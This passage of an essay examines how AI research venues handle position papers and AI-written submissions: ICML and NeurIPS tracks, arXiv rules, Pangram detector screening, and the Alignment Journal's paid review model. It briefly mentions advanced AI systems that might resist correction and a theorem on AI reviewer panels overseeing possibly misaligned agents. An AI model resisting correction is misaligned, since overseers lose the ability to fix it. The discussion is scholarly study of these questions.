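The support is more open to challenge. Chopra illustrates the method with many examples, which can show that it is usable but not that it works better than the alternatives, unless the author also looks for failures. A concept can also open up research and still be mistaken. Eighteenth-century chemists did a great deal of research on phlogiston, a substance they thought burning released, but it does not exist. A pragmatist can answer that phlogiston was useful until the oxygen theory explained more, but Chopra would then need to explain when researchers should abandon a fruitful concept.

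Chopra argues against both scientific realists, who the paper says suppose that science reveals ultimate truths, and quietists, who dismiss metaphysical puzzles as useless. Both views have real defenders, but many realists claim only that successful theories are approximately true, and a reviewer should check that the paper answers this weaker version. A realist might also object that it matters whether a model can suffer even if the question never leads to an experiment. Chopra could reasonably reply that how people treat the model is itself a practical consequence, but then the value of a concept would depend on more than the research it leads to.

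The requirement that a position be falsifiable fits this paper worst. No observation could refute a claim about how people *should* judge concepts. Evidence could count against the narrower claim that Chopra's method produces more useful research than other approaches, but gathering it would take years. Since ICML accepted the paper, the reviewers presumably took "falsifiable" to mean that a good argument could defeat the position.

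Other authors have adapted their papers more directly to the word "falsifiable". Maria Perez-Ortiz argues that AI should serve the whole planet and not only humans. The abstract makes what it calls a falsifiable claim: AI systems optimised without regard to their wider effects are more likely to worsen instability in social and ecological systems than to reduce it. The claim is empirical in form, but it is hard to imagine a study that could test it in time to matter to a reviewer.

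### Judging an argument one rejects

ICML tells reviewers that they need not agree with a position to recommend the paper. This instruction is hard to follow because disagreement affects how reviewers judge several of the other criteria. People look harder for flaws in an argument when they dislike its conclusion. Agreement can be a problem too, since a reviewer who has long held the same view may find it obvious, and ICML excludes obvious positions.

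It is easier to separate the argument from the conclusion when a paper contains claims of different strengths. In *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, another of ICML's 2026 papers, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani dispute a well-known finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR reported exponential growth in capabilities since 2019. Ge and colleagues fitted METR's data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off:

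$$C(t) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}} .$$

Here $C$ is the measured capability at time $t$, $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ sets the speed of growth and $t_0$ is the inflection point, after which yearly gains start to shrink. The proportional growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{C}\frac{dC}{dt} = k\left(1-\frac{C}{L}\right).$$

When capability is at a tenth of the ceiling, this rate is still 90% of its starting value, so noisy data can hardly distinguish the sigmoid from an exponential. The rate falls to half its starting value only at the inflection point. Small differences in the data or fitting method can therefore move the estimated inflection by years. METR had found that a sigmoid would put the inflection far in the future, while Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed.

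Reviewers who expect AI to keep growing exponentially can assess this paper without setting that opinion aside. Two groups fitted the same kind of curve and got opposite answers, which is good support for the claim that such forecasts are fragile but much weaker support for the title. Ge and colleagues say they aim to expose this fragility, not to make a rigorous forecast. A fair reviewer could accept the paper and ask for a more modest title, much as a TMLR reviewer would ask authors to narrow a claim.

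A paper whose only claim is a contested value judgement has no such fallback. How much this matters depends on how selective the track is. Suppose a paper is well argued, but reviewers who reject its thesis mark it down half the time, while all other reviewers support it. With three independent reviewers, its chances are as follows.

| Support needed | A tenth of reviewers reject the thesis | Half of reviewers reject the thesis |
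|---|---|---|
| Two of three reviewers | 99% | 84% |
| All three reviewers | 86% | 42% |

Compared with an equally well-argued uncontroversial paper, a controversial one has a slightly lower chance of acceptance if two favourable reviews out of three are enough, but half the chance if it needs all three. Area chairs don't count votes this mechanically, but a track that accepts 8% of its submissions can fill its places without any paper that divides its reviewers. NeurIPS's first-year policy of accepting very few papers probably worked against its aim of stimulating debate, and the lack of a rebuttal made it harder for authors to persuade a hostile reviewer.

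ICML's compulsory section on alternative views is the best safeguard either conference has. It makes good use of reviewers who disagree with the thesis, because they are well placed to tell whether the author has described the opposing view fairly. NeurIPS encourages such a section in 2026 but doesn't require it.

A little evidence suggests that people can judge these papers consistently. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* that the two chairs of ICML's position track separately assessed every paper that area chairs had nominated for an award, and ranked them almost identically. But the nominated papers had already impressed their reviewers, and the rankings don't show whether the chairs agreed with the theses. A better test would be to ask reviewers for their opinion of the thesis before they read the paper, then compare the scores given by supporters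 and opponents.

### Timely topics and slow ideas

ICML wants position papers on "timely topics that need our community's attention" and counts timeliness towards a paper's significance. Its 2026 award went to a paper on an urgent subject, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann's *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. It argues that methods for preventing harmful output also help those who want AI models to censor or manipulate, and matches current alignment techniques with possible and actual cases of this misuse. The chairs praised the paper for its real-world evidence and for making an argument that applies to any authority, not just one country or company.

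In the abstract of their paper, which won ICML's *Outstanding Position Paper Award*, Ball and Hackemann call for a discussion "now" because people are quickly adopting AI as a source of information while politics is becoming more authoritarian. Those trends make the problem more pressing, but the central argument does not depend on them, because a technique that can remove any chosen kind of output can always remove political criticism. The paper is both topical and conceptual, which is probably the easiest combination to publish in these tracks.

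The honourable mention went to a paper on the mismatch between deepfake research and the harm done by non-consensual AI-generated sexual images. In 2025, the papers ICML chose for talks included one urging AI safety researchers to prioritise the future of work and another on what AI regulation can learn from social media regulation (dblp, *42nd ICML 2025*, 2025). These are reasonable subjects for a conference discussion, but none of them required anticipating a problem that most of the field did not yet recognise.

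The tracks can still accept purely conceptual work. In another 2026 ICML paper, Tushita Jha, Rory Švarc and Mateusz Bagiński distinguish three concepts that researchers all call "AI alignment". They argue that a measure which promotes alignment in one sense can be counterproductive in another, because the concepts rest on different ideas of what could go wrong. They turn this distinction into a position by recommending, among other things, that researchers distinguish alignment as an ideal from the measurable stand-ins they use in experiments, and state the nontechnical assumptions behind their concept of alignment.

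*Risks from Learned Optimization* could have met the 2026 rules with similar changes. It would have needed a title such as "Developers should test for goals that differ from the training objective", a section answering sceptics and a list of actions. It would also have had to fit its argument into eight or nine pages, a fraction of its actual length. An experimental paper can move extra results to an appendix without much loss, but an argument is hard to judge when half its steps are in the appendix.

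Timeliness would have been the bigger obstacle in 2019, when the systems the paper describes were still hypothetical and a reviewer could have called the topic premature. A few years later the same argument would have seemed timely but been less useful as a warning. A criterion that rewards current interest most disadvantages long-horizon work when that work could do the most good.

NeurIPS handles this better in its 2026 call. It asks for a contribution to a debate that "is or should be" of contemporary interest, and expects authors to make that case rather than rely on a fashionable subject. An author can therefore argue that the field is neglecting a problem. It will take several years of accepted papers to tell whether reviewers accept such arguments.

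Neither track helps a theoretical project such as *Logical Induction*, which proves results and recommends no policy. Such work still belongs in the main tracks and has to meet their usual criteria. The yearly deadlines are also harder on slow work than on responses to this year's news. Someone who finishes a three-year argument in March, just after ICML's deadline, has to compress it for NeurIPS by May.

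It is difficult to tell how many of these papers were written because of the tracks. The growth in submissions suggests that many researchers had arguments they wanted to publish, but some would have written them anyway and posted them as preprints. arXiv's 2025 rule requires position papers to be accepted for publication before they can be posted in its computer-science section, which gives those researchers another reason to submit to a conference.

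## AI-written papers and new barriers to argument papers

arXiv brought in its rule on position papers because AI had made them very cheap to produce. A language model can write a plausible argument from a single prompt. An experimental paper also needs code, data and results that agree with one another, although coding agents increasingly supply those too. A reviewer who wants to know whether an argument is sound still has to follow it step by step, however little time its author spent on it.

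Suppose a position paper used to take 100 hours to write and now takes two with AI, while three reviewers still spend four hours each on it. Reviewing used to take about an eighth as long as writing and now takes six times as long. At the 8% acceptance rate of the first NeurIPS position track, each accepted paper would once have required an average of 1,250 hours of writing. If AI-written papers were accepted at the same rate, each would now require 25. These hours are invented, and AI-written papers would probably be accepted less often, but an author who mainly wants a longer publication list has far less reason than before to hold back a weak argument.

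### arXiv's peer-review rule

In *Attention Authors*, posted on 31 October 2025, arXiv said that review articles (surveys of existing research) and position papers submitted to its computer-science category must come with proof that a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. Other categories may do the same if they see a similar rise in such papers.

arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and it described many of them as "little more than annotated bibliographies". Its volunteer moderators check that submissions meet basic scholarly standards but do not review them in depth, and arXiv wanted them to spend their time on new research. According to 404 Media, a technology news site, arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of old rules. It had never accepted many review articles, and had made exceptions for those of academic interest by known researchers.

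The rule does not apply to research papers on how science and technology affect society, so a study that measures the effects of an AI law should still be accepted without peer review, but a paper arguing for a new AI law may not be. Much writing on AI governance combines research with argument.

arXiv published no data to support its reasoning, so Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested it. They used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract, then estimated how many were AI-written with two detectors. One of these, a commercial product called Pangram, flagged 43.3% of the computer-science papers of the restricted types from 2025 and 23.3% of the others. arXiv was right that the problem was more common among the restricted papers. But Elazar and Antoniak put the number of restricted papers at about 12,000 and the number of others at 141,000, and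 estimate that nearly six times as many AI-written papers were of the unrestricted kind.

Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time. That is too strong, because moderators can reject a whole type of paper fairly quickly, which they can't do with ordinary research. The study also had no access to the submissions arXiv had rejected. Its main measure probably exaggerates how much of each paper AI wrote. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 57.9% of them.

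Elazar and Antoniak's evidence on which fields the rule affects most is more convincing. About 49% of the papers in arXiv's Computers & Society section were of the restricted types, compared with 2.4% in computer vision. The section won't lose half of its papers, since conferences will accept some of them first and others are exempt as research on society. Still, a rule meant to stop low-effort surveys mostly affects fields where people publish arguments and syntheses. Elazar and Antoniak counted position papers together with reviews and surveys, so we can't tell from their figures whether position papers were themselves a problem.

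Under the rule, position-paper tracks help determine which arguments appear on arXiv, where most machine-learning researchers look for new work. They did not have this role when ICML opened the first one. Researchers can post a research paper on arXiv the day they finish it, but those who submitted a position paper to NeurIPS in May 2026 had to wait until late September for a decision. If NeurIPS rejected the paper and they tried ICML next, they could not post it before May 2027, a year after they had finished it. A journal such as TMLR is faster, if its editors consider the paper within scope.

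The conferences' own formatting rules make position papers very easy for arXiv's initial filter to catch. A contact at arXiv told Elazar and Antoniak that the filter checks only the title and abstract, and that a human moderator then decides on the papers it flags. ICML position papers already carry the label "Position:" in their titles, and NeurIPS suggests that abstracts include the words "This position paper argues that". An author could post a version with a different title and a small experiment, and it might pass as research. *Risks from Learned Optimization* might have passed unchanged, because it analyses a possible phenomenon rather than arguing for a policy. Because authors can avoid the rule by describing their work differently, it mainly catches people who don't know how the filter works.

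Authors can still publish an argument on their own website or on the Alignment Forum. Some universities offer a more formal option, such as the Stanford Digital Repository, which advertises to Stanford authors affected by the rule that they can post such papers there and get a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes a document easier to cite. Independent researchers don't have a university repository to use.

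### How NeurIPS screened its position papers

NeurIPS tried to keep AI-written arguments out of its 2026 position track. Its call allowed authors to use AI in their research but required people to write the paper, with AI limited to "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to declare how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule. The main programme had a different policy.

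The track's chairs used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to check compliance. By default, Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those with a probability above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows flagged. Of the 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. Those papers may still contain human-written text, because Pangram can flag a window that is only partly AI-generated.

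The chairs had not expected so many, so for comparison they ran the detector on submissions to NeurIPS's datasets track and on papers accepted by FAccT. FAccT is a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and its papers often resemble position papers.

| Papers | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
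| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The 159 FAccT papers from 2022 predate ChatGPT, so the zeros in that row are good evidence that Pangram does not misclassify this kind of human prose as AI text. Elazar and Antoniak likewise found no false positives among the computer-science papers they tested from 2020 to 2022. The 2025 FAccT papers are a weaker comparison because they had all passed peer review, which may have removed AI-written papers, and they came a year before the sharp rise in both NeurIPS tracks.

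The datasets track is the more useful comparison because its papers are also submissions, to the same conference in the same two years. In 2026, position papers were more than four times as likely as datasets papers to score 90% or more. This is the best available evidence that argument papers are more exposed to AI writing than papers that have to present data. But AI use is growing quickly in both tracks, and the share of papers scoring 50% or more was larger in the 2026 datasets track than in the 2025 position track.

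#### Smaller windows and two small tests

A few AI-written sentences, which the rule might allow, could cause a whole 300-word window to be flagged. The chairs therefore ran Pangram again with windows of about 100 words. The share of position papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to about 2%, but 62.3% of the papers still scored at least 50%.

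Smaller windows also make the detector miss more AI-written text. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten entire position papers and scored them with each window size. With the default windows, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word windows, only seven reached 90%, and with 50-word windows none did. The chairs chose 100 words as a compromise. A 90% cut-off would then have missed three of the ten papers, so the 12.7% is probably an undercount.

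In a separate test, the chairs took a 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 alter it. Some alterations were clearly within the rule, such as proofreading. Others were borderline, such as translating the passage into another language and back, or clearly against the rule, such as writing a new passage from a one-sentence plan. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones. It never flagged a passage when GPT-5.5 had written only the last 20% or less.

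This test matters most for the fairness of the screening, because few authors in 2026 submit prose that no software has touched. What they need to know is whether permitted editing can look like forbidden writing, and ten passages are too few to rule that out. Suppose Pangram wrongly flagged a certain kind of permitted editing with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no flags in ten independent passages is $(1-p)^{10}$, which stays above 5% as long as

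$$p < 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26 .$$

So the test can't rule out an error rate of one in four per passage. The papers also all came from one conference, and one model did all the editing.

The chairs' cut-offs protected authors from most errors of this kind. They rejected a paper only if Pangram had flagged at least half of its windows, and usually at least 80%, so scattered false alarms would not have led to rejection. But authors could still be wrongly rejected if their permitted edits affected the whole paper in the same way, for example if they wrote in a second language and had a model smooth every paragraph, because the false alarms would then not be scattered.

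#### Rejections and appeals

The chairs combined the scores with other evidence about the authors.

| Pangram score | Other evidence | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None required | 77 | Rejection without appeal |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or had another paper desk-rejected | 79 | Rejection without appeal |
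| 50% or more | The authors had denied using AI or not answered the question | 22 | Rejection without appeal |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejection unless the authors could show that they had followed the rule |

In total, the chairs rejected 178 papers outright and requested proof for 123 more, so the screening affected almost a third of all submissions. It was still lenient in one respect, because about 600 papers scored at least 50% with the smaller windows and roughly half of those avoided any penalty.

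The 79 rejections in the second row are the hardest to justify. Submitting several solo papers at once is a reasonable warning sign, since AI makes it easy. But this criterion also allowed the chairs to reject a paper without appeal because one of its authors had contributed to a different paper that broke the rule, while an otherwise identical paper by other people went to appeal.

Authors who appealed had until 15 June 2026 to provide an online version history. It had to include a draft from before they used AI that already contained the paper's substance, a version from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final text. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new content and that a person had checked the result. The chairs would consider other evidence if the authors gave good reasons. The call for papers had contained no instruction to keep such a record, so someone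 who wrote in an ordinary file and saved over it each day could have followed the rule but been unable to prove it. It is unknown how many of the 123 appealed or how many succeeded.

### Bans and submission limits

Other organisers have tried to handle AI-written papers without deciding who wrote the prose. For its 2026 conference, ICLR allowed authors to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. It also ran detectors, but only to choose which papers area chairs should check more closely. ICLR acted only if an area chair found concrete evidence of a violation, such as a reference to a nonexistent paper. This is fairer to authors than relying on a detector's score, but it takes more work from area chairs, who are already short of time.

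arXiv began to punish similar evidence in May 2026. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer-science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. As 404 Media reports, the examples included invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from the experiments. Dietterich added that banned authors would afterwards need acceptance at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they could post anything.

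By July the penalty sounded milder. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that authors could ask for reinstatement after the year, and that only some would then have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before arXiv lifted the restriction. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, except those whose names were added without permission. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

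The ban should work better against bad experimental papers than against bad arguments. A moderator can point to invented numbers and placeholder tables as errors, but a fluent argument with real references contains no such evidence, even if its author never read it.

Submission limits require no evidence. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new submissions a month and three active ones at a time. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Dietterich blamed a fairly small proportion of authors who submit many poor papers, and said that careful authors can wait days or weeks as a result. A limit of two papers a month doesn't constrain researchers who do slow work, and they benefit if the queue gets shorter.

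ICLR has stricter limits for newcomers in 2027. Each author may submit up to 20 papers, but only one with no author qualified to review, which generally means that none has published at a major AI conference. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 were such papers. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of them and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by programme committee members, but it describes many of these submissions as excellent.

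One paper a year is enough for a newcomer with a single long project. The limit is harder on a philosopher or economist with a long record in another field, whom ICLR treats as a beginner. ICLR admits this, and it also admits that the rule gives outsiders a reason to offer authorship to an insider who did none of the work. Readers would then not know whether an insider listed on a conceptual paper contributed to the argument or was added only because the paper needed a reviewer.

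Submission limits work only against people who submit a lot. If a thousand people each send one AI-written argument paper to a conference, none of them exceeds the limit, and the reviewers have as much to read as they would without it.

### The dispute over AI-written argument

The Alignment Journal, the new journal most open to argument-driven safety research, allows authors to use AI, while the NeurIPS position track requires a person to write the text.

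The NeurIPS chairs give three reasons for their rule. AI-generated prose is often slick but can depart from what its author meant. Reviewers then have to do the checking that the author should have done. If it is unclear whether the ideas came from the author or the model, it is also unclear who deserves credit.

The worry that a model will change an author's meaning is more serious for arguments than for experiments. If a model writes up an experimental result badly, readers can still check the data, but in a conceptual paper the wording is most of the content. For example, an author may believe that an advanced system *could* resist correction under certain conditions, and a model polishing the paragraph may change this to a claim that such systems *will* resist it. The new sentence reads better but needs quite different support. An author who writes every sentence has at least had to choose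 between "could" and "will".

However, an argument's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and a reviewer can look for a counterexample in the same way. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the ideas are human. Since NeurIPS lets authors use AI in their research, someone could ask a model for an entire argument, rewrite it in their own words and pass the screening. Rewriting takes time, which discourages mass submission, and it makes the author read the argument, but these benefits have little to do with who thought of it.

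Detectors also can't distinguish careless use of AI from careful use. Elazar and Antoniak point out that researchers have legitimate reasons to use AI in their writing, such as making their English clearer, and that current tools can't separate such uses from wholesale generation. The NeurIPS chairs accept this and argue that authors who rely heavily on AI should have to show that they did so responsibly, because that work would otherwise fall to reviewers.

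Avasthi (2026) objects more broadly to arXiv's restrictions, including its peer-review rule for position papers. arXiv based its monthly limit on how much time its volunteers have, so their time now determines how much science enters the record. Avasthi thinks AI-assisted work is still human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results, and sees the rules as an attempt to preserve a system built for slower times.

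Avasthi's essay is a fair test of the NeurIPS rule. Avasthi dictated complaints and ideas to Claude, had it organise them into a post, argued with it and revised the draft wherever they disagreed. The chairs would probably count this process as a person editing AI-written work, which their rule forbids. Yet the essay has a clear thesis and an author who stands behind it, and readers can dispute its reasoning without knowing which sentences came from the model. Avasthi also told readers how the essay was made, which a detector could not have shown.

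The NeurIPS chairs, however, had 969 papers and too little reviewing time to find out which authors had worked as carefully as Avasthi and which had pasted in a prompt. The human-writing rule is a reasonable way to ration that time, but it is much harder to defend as a judgement on the quality of AI-assisted arguments, because the chairs scored the prose and rejected papers before anyone had reviewed the reasoning.

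Sigurðsson warns that tools for detecting AI text soon become outdated, because the models improve and authors adapt to the checks. The chairs seem to expect a shift from detectors to records, and predict that an audit trail like the one they asked for in appeals will become standard. Someone who has worked on an argument for two years should have plenty of dated notes and drafts to show, provided they know from the start that they will need them.

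## The Alignment Journal: a venue built for theory and argument

The Alignment Journal plans to use AI-text detectors only to prompt editors to look more closely at a paper, not to reject it. The journal relies on paid reviewers to check the reasoning. Its managing editors are Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Data61, Australia's national information technology laboratory. They opened the journal to all authors in October 2026, after two trial runs with conference proceedings.

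### Why the founders wanted a journal

In their April 2026 plans, the Alignment Journal's founders criticise every existing outlet. Mathematics and philosophy journals can publish relevant papers, but they are slow, expensive and conservative, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature or the problems behind it. Machine-learning conferences are faster, but they favour short-term capabilities over understanding and rely on rushed reviewers from a limited pool. Workshops filter papers poorly and are expensive to attend, and forum posts rarely get expert review.

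The founders offer no data for these claims. Their complaint about conferences fits the NeurIPS scoring scale, which ties the top scores to strong evaluation, but they take little account of the position-paper tracks or SaTML. The gap in existing venues is clearest for papers that define and analyse AI systems in general, without recommending a policy or running an experiment.

The founders also wanted to bring together two groups with a low opinion of each other. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, an account of the journal's forerunner, some academics consider alignment research sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, while some alignment researchers consider academia slow, incremental and unwilling to face the hard problems. The organisers see a lot of truth in both complaints. They point out that game theory and cybernetics grew faster after an early conference led to a journal.

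The founders decided against a conference because they wanted to publish research continuously and draw reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, and because a meeting would take a lot of extra work. They concede that deadlines make people work faster, but think deadlines also make reviews sloppy. They hope to speed up reviewers with payment and authors with periodic awards.

The editors at the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of a yearly conference, independently came to a similar view of deadlines. On 29 October 2026 the journal replaced its single deadline with rolling submission. Its editors had found that when they assigned all the reviewers at once, they chose them by availability, not necessarily by expertise.

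### Two trials in Berkeley

ILIAD is a series of conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment. About 120 people attended the first, in Berkeley in 2024, and its proceedings contained nine papers. The organisers had feared a shortage of submissions, but they received enough and were satisfied with their quality. They were much less happy with the reviewing, because they had randomly assigned each author two papers to review and people often got work outside their expertise. The whole process took more than eight months.

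For the proceedings of the 2025 meeting, ODYSSEY, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not it was favourable. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", which appears beside the author's. Reviewing an accepted paper cost about $850, with an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus the abstract. The proceedings were non-archival, so authors risked little by taking part.

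A reviewer abstract is meant to contain what a reader would most want to see before starting the paper. The organisers suggested 150 to 500 words and asked reviewers to describe specific weaknesses instead of giving an overall verdict.

One of the ODYSSEY papers, by Aryeh Brill, presents a mathematical model of how AI systems improve as they grow. The system in the model has limited capacity, which it can use for circuits that each help with a single task or for circuits that take up more capacity but help with every task. Brill reports in the abstract that general capabilities appear abruptly once the system is large enough. Rif A. Saurous, who wrote the reviewer abstract, reports the same finding but adds that nothing in the model learns, and that it leaves out training and the supply of data. Saurous also notes that the paper doesn't explain why so many general circuits appear at once.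 These caveats matter when citing the paper as evidence about real systems.

Reviewer abstracts may be even more useful for conceptual work. In his abstract for a decision-theory paper by Abram Demski, Daniel Herrmann explains that the main contribution is a clearer definition of a fair decision problem, and warns that readers who want surprising mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". A conference reviewer might have treated the same observation as a reason to reject the paper. The founders chose these examples, so the typical reviewer abstract may be less informative.

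Authors and reviewers argued very little over the abstracts, although the organisers had expected them to. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer follow-up questions after the conference, so payment should perhaps depend on the whole discussion. The conference deadline could also explain the difference. By April 2026 the organisers had neither paid the reviewers nor asked them what they thought of the scheme, and there was no unpaid group for comparison. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence for the reviewer abstract than for payment.

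### Claims that outlast a model

The Alignment Journal publishes research on the scientific foundations of understanding, predicting and steering AI. It is especially interested in work that might apply to future superintelligent systems. A paper's claim must remain important after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Theorems, formal frameworks and "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong" can all meet this test. Experiments are welcome if they support or challenge such a claim.

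One of the first submissions, *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, shows what the editors have in mind. It considers a panel of AI reviewers that must approve another AI's plans, although none of the reviewers may fully share the goals of the person they serve. Let $\Delta u_P$ be what that person gains from a plan compared with a safe default, and let $\Delta u_1$ and $\Delta u_2$ be the gains to two reviewers by their own standards. Suppose that the first reviewer values speed too much and the second values it too little by the same amount $s$:

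$$\Delta u_1 = \Delta u_P + s, \qquad \Delta u_2 = \Delta u_P - s .$$

Adding the two equations gives

$$\Delta u_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\Delta u_1 + \Delta u_2).$$

If each reviewer honestly approves only plans that do not make it worse off, any plan both approve leaves the person at least as well off as the default. Two copies of the first reviewer would not protect the person in this way, because both would approve a harmful plan if it were fast enough.

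The paper proves that a general version of this condition is both necessary and sufficient. A rule that lets a plan through despite $k$ disapprovals is safe exactly when the condition still holds after any $k$ reviewers are removed. With four reviewers, two with each bias, the rule could therefore allow one disapproval. The paper includes experiments with existing models, but the theorem's importance doesn't depend on those models.

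Papers must also meet the criteria of correctness, insight and value. Correctness means that proofs hold, arguments are sound and serious caveats appear prominently, in the abstract if necessary. This standard is demanding for arguments about future AI, because reviewers can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises but often can't tell whether the premises are true. As at TMLR, authors will find it easier to defend a conditional claim than a forecast.

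Insight means advancing a principled understanding of intelligent systems. Better benchmark scores alone usually do not qualify, but a paper that usefully brings known results together can.

The value criterion separates the journal most clearly from TMLR, which requires only that some readers would be interested. An Alignment Journal paper has to be "the most valuable thing to read now" for at least some people in the field. Papers that might be useful to someone one day belong on arXiv or in a venue that judges only correctness. This standard is strict but suits specialised work, since a paper that only ten people need can meet it. The word "now" suits long-horizon research less well. Taken literally, it could exclude a theorem about systems that may be ten years away, though an editor could reply that researchers need to start on the problem now.

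The editors say they would like more negative results. They invite impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to formalise an idea, provided the author can explain the failure. A researcher who spends two years looking for a definition of a safely correctable agent, for example, could publish an explanation of why every candidate fails. None of the venues discussed earlier specifically invites failed attempts of this kind.

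The journal does not invite papers on every failed experiment. A report that a training penalty did not stop three chatbots from agreeing with users' mistakes would probably not qualify, because the finding depends on those three models. A paper on Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders would need to include an argument about what such tools can establish in general.

### What the editors decline

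The editors decline papers without review if they clearly fail the criteria. The left column below lists the common cases they name, and the right column lists where such work might go instead.

| Declined without review | Possible alternative |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and dataset papers | NeurIPS datasets track |
| Attacks and defences that do not engage with theory | SaTML |
| Agenda and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution | ICML and NeurIPS position-paper tracks |
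| Tests of what models can do or tend to do, without a theoretical or conceptual advance | Conference main tracks, TMLR |
| Interpretability findings about a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish | Conference main tracks, TMLR |
| Training techniques without a principled basis, judged mainly by performance | Conference main tracks |
| Surveys without deep synthesis | Few good ones, since TMLR also wants surveys to draw new connections |

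For now, the journal is also unlikely to review work on the ethics, governance or social effects of AI, on human-AI interaction, or on security engineering. ICML's prize-winning position paper on alignment methods as tools for censors would probably fall outside its scope. Tushita Jha and colleagues' distinction between three concepts of alignment would be more likely to fit.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* fits the journal's scope almost perfectly. *Logical Induction* fits the subject matter just as well, but could conflict with the journal's rule on prior publication. The journal is archival, and accepts an expanded conference paper only if the expansion adds something substantial, such as new theoretical results. Adding proofs that the conference version omitted is not enough. Publishing a short conference version of a hundred-page theoretical work may therefore make the full version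 ineligible.

Authors must post a preprint before they submit. arXiv's peer-review rule would prevent them from doing this with position papers, so the journal exempts types of paper that the appropriate server does not allow.

### Confidential discussion, public names

A senior editor usually recruits an action editor, who finds the reviewers and runs the discussion. Authors may suggest reviewers, but the editor normally invites only one of them. The journal's website also lists each paper that passes the initial check, and any researcher can volunteer to review it. Editors judge volunteers by their expertise, as they do other candidates. The founders expect people to write better reviews of papers they want to read. Because the list is public, outsiders can work out which papers were later rejected or withdrawn, which may put off some authors.

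Under the April plans, the review process is "semi-confidential". Reviewers stay anonymous but know who the authors are, because the founders think preprints and AI make it hopeless to keep authors anonymous. The discussion stays private so that both sides can be frank. Reviewers may ask the authors questions before writing a first report, so that a simple misunderstanding doesn't shape the whole review.

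If the journal accepts a paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default along with the reviewer abstract, which it now calls a review summary. If it rejects the paper, the reviewers stay anonymous, but the authors may publish the discussion. The founders acknowledge that a reviewer could still unfairly block a good paper anonymously. The rule may also make reviewers too cautious, because a reviewer who supports a paper that turns out to be wrong is named, while one who blocks a good paper is not.

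The founders considered having editors write the summaries, since an editor might be more neutral. They chose reviewers because reviewers read the paper more closely and the journal pays them. Authors do not have to endorse the summary, but if they can't get a passage changed, they may withdraw the paper, even after acceptance. The possibility of withdrawal gives the editor a reason to soften a caveat that the author strongly dislikes, which is often the caveat readers most need.

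### What a review would pay

In April the founders planned to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. They gave one possible formula, under which a reviewer would earn

$$P = q\,(100 + 20n) + 100w + 300a$$

dollars. Here $n$ is the number of pages, not counting appendices, and $w$ is the number of weeks by which the review beats a four-week deadline. The multiplier $q$ is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for a standard one, and $a$ is 1 if the reviewer also writes the reviewer abstract and 0 otherwise.

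For a 20-page paper, the base pay is $500. A standard review that arrives one week early earns

$$500 + 100 = 600 ,$$

and an excellent one that arrives two weeks early, from the reviewer who also writes the abstract, earns

$$2 \times 500 + 2 \times 100 + 300 = 1{,}500 .$$

Two reviews of the first kind and one of the second would cost $2,700, close to the $3,000 per paper that the founders consider reasonable. They compare the $3,000 with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce.

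The formula rewards care more than speed. On a 20-page paper, an excellent review earns an extra $500, as much as five weeks of speed bonus. But the page count excludes appendices, which suits a theory journal poorly because authors often put long proofs there. A 30-page paper with every proof in the main text has a base of $700. If the authors move 20 pages of proofs to an appendix, the base falls to $300, although the reviewer still has to check them. The founders planned to handle long appendices with an "effective" page count but didn't specify how it would work.

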